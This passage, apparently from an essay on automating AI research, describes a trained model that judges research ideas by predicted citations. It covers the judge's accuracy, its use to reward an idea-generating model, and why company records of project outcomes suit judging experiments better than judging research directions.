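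Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model. In computer science, though, GPT-5.4 scored 87.5% and the trained judge 83.5%. The judge scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after its training period, so it hadn't simply memorized which papers became famous. Tong and colleagues also report that its skill carried over to fields it hadn't trained on. One of Field's participants had said that improvement at evaluating ideas in new areas might persuade them that self-improving AI was closer.

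They then used the judge to train another model to propose ideas. The model wrote several ideas in response to the same paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. The trained model's ideas won more comparisons than the original model's, but the judge compared only descriptions, so the wins don't show whether any of the ideas would work.

An accurate judge could shorten the five hours a researcher would need to consider ten directions. Suppose the judge compares every pair and picks the better direction 80% of the time, with independent errors, and the researcher reads only the directions that lose at most two of their nine comparisons. She would read about two on average, which takes an hour, and the best of the ten would be among them about 74% of the time. Real judges would probably do worse, because close calls are harder than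 the pairs in the training data and a judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

The larger problem is that citation counts don't measure how useful a project would be to a particular company. In one example, the judge correctly preferred a paper on a training algorithm to one on generating practice data, partly on the grounds that algorithms would stay relevant for longer. That is a sensible way to predict citations, but it doesn't tell the researcher with the duplicate-page project whether two weeks on her filter would help her company more than two weeks on an optimizer. The judge also read abstracts of finished papers, which usually report the results, whereas she has to choose before there are any.

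A company could replace citations with its own records, such as which projects improved a released model. Toner and colleagues note that leading AI companies are unusually well placed to collect data on their own research. But 1,000 finished projects would provide only 1,000 outcomes, even if they were compared in almost 500,000 pairs, and the records would still omit projects nobody tried. For experiment design, agents can produce thousands of scored trials, including failures, in a few weeks. Companies should therefore be able to train a reliable judge of experiments well before a reliable judge of research directions.
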